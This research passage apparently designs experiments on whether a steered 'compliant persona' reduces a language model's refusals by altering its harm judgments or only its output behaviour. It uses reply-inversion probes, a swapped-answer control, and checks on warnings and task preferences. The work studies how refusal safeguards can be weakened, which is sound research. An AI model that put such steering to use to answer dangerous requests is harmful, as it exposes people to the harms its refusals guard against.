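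Location alone wouldn't show whether the persona changes the judgment of harm, so the experimenter also needs to measure harm verdicts. The reply-inversion test works well for a compliant persona. The unsteered model should answer "Certainly" when asked whether a dangerous request could cause harm. A persona that makes the model judge the request safe should change this answer to "No". A persona that only makes the model agreeable should leave it unchanged, and might also make the model answer "Certainly" for harmless requests, where the right answer is "No". A second version with the two answers swapped would show whether the model just prefers one word.

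If refusals fall while the verdicts stay the same, the persona could be acting only on the output gate, or it could be weakening the harm judgment's influence on behaviour more widely. Warnings and choices between tasks would help distinguish the two. If the persona affects only the gate, the model should answer the dangerous request but still add a warning, and it should still prefer a harmless task when offered one. If the persona weakens the judgment's wider influence, the warnings and the preference should fade too, even though the model still calls the request harmful.
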